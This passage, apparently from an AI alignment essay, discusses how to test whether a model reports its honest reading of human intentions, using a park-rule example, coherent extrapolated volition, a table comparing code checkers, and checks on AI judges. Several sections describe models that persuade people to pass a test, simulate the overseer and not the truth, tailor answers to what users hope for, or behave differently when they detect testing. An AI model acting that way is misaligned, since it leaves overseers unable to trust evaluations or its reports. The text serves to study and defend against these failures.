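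The council officials with the park rule might first agree that cars should stay out and ambulances should be allowed in. They might then suggest that the rule is meant to prevent danger, notice that this would also ban fast cyclists, and decide either that those cyclists should be banned or that the park is for more than safety. Their eventual answer about delivery robots would be better evidence of their aims than their first reaction. It could also be a new decision, in which case the model was right to call the question open at the start.

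Yudkowsky took the idea much further in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). He imagined someone who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. They pick box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense they want box B. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, at least where their wishes would then agree. He recognised that those wishes might develop unpredictably, contradict one another, or end up so far from present views that people today would find them hard to understand.

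Nobody can carry out that extrapolation, so it can't provide the right answers. It also requires assumptions about which changes count as thinking better, much as inferring people's goals requires assumptions about which of their choices are mistakes. As a modest substitute, developers could give people accurate information, opposing arguments and a few weeks to consider them, then ask what they think.

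But a persuasive model could pass this test by changing people's minds. If it chooses which facts they hear and in what order, their agreement at the end may show only how well it argues. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar difficulty with conversations in which a model helps people understand how it works. The person's replies are part of the process, which makes it hard to repeat an evaluation or tell what caused the result. Kim and colleagues say their approach relies on a cooperative model and may not suit one that is trying to deceive.

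Developers could reduce the problem by keeping the model away from the people whose views it has to predict. The model would record its prediction first, and those people would then get their information from other sources. Different groups could also hear the arguments from different advisers. If the groups reached the same conclusion, no single adviser is likely to have produced it. If their conclusions were very different, the question may have had no settled answer, in which case a model that confidently predicted one would have been wrong.

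### Combining the tests

A model that passes one of these tests may fail another. The table shows how four possible code checkers would do, on the assumption that the engineer would miss both the planted faults and the difference between the two versions of the program.

| Code checker | Reworded requests | Faults a specialist planted | Two versions that can't both be correct | Programs known to be sound |
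|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled direct translator | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Simulator of the engineer | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Simulator of the specialist | Passes | Passes | Fails if the specialist would approve both | Passes |
| Model that rejects everything | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The tests would still share some weaknesses. Several use one AI model to write questions for another or judge its answers, so a mistake that both models make could go unnoticed. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) describes useful checks on such judges. Researchers can remove the evidence a judge needs and see whether it still approves, reword its instructions, reverse the question so that "yes" becomes the wrong answer, or plant a single error and see whether it lowers only the relevant score. These checks can expose an unreliable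 judge, but researchers can only plant errors they already know about.

A model that can tell when people are testing it could also pass everything in the table and behave differently at work. A company could guard against this by saving the verdicts its code checker gives in ordinary use and looking them up when someone finds a fault. Nobody knew, when the model gave those verdicts, which ones would become test questions. If the company had also saved the model's internal activity, probes could add evidence about what the model represented at the time. This check would still miss faults that never cause trouble.

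For questions that people haven't settled, developers can at least test whether a model gives everyone the same answer. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and two council officials ask the model whether the ban covers delivery robots. One mentions that they would love to see the robots there, and the other that they can't stand them. The rule's wording and history are the same for both, so if the model gives each official the answer they hope for, it is responding to their preferences. Developers can see this without deciding whether robots are vehicles.
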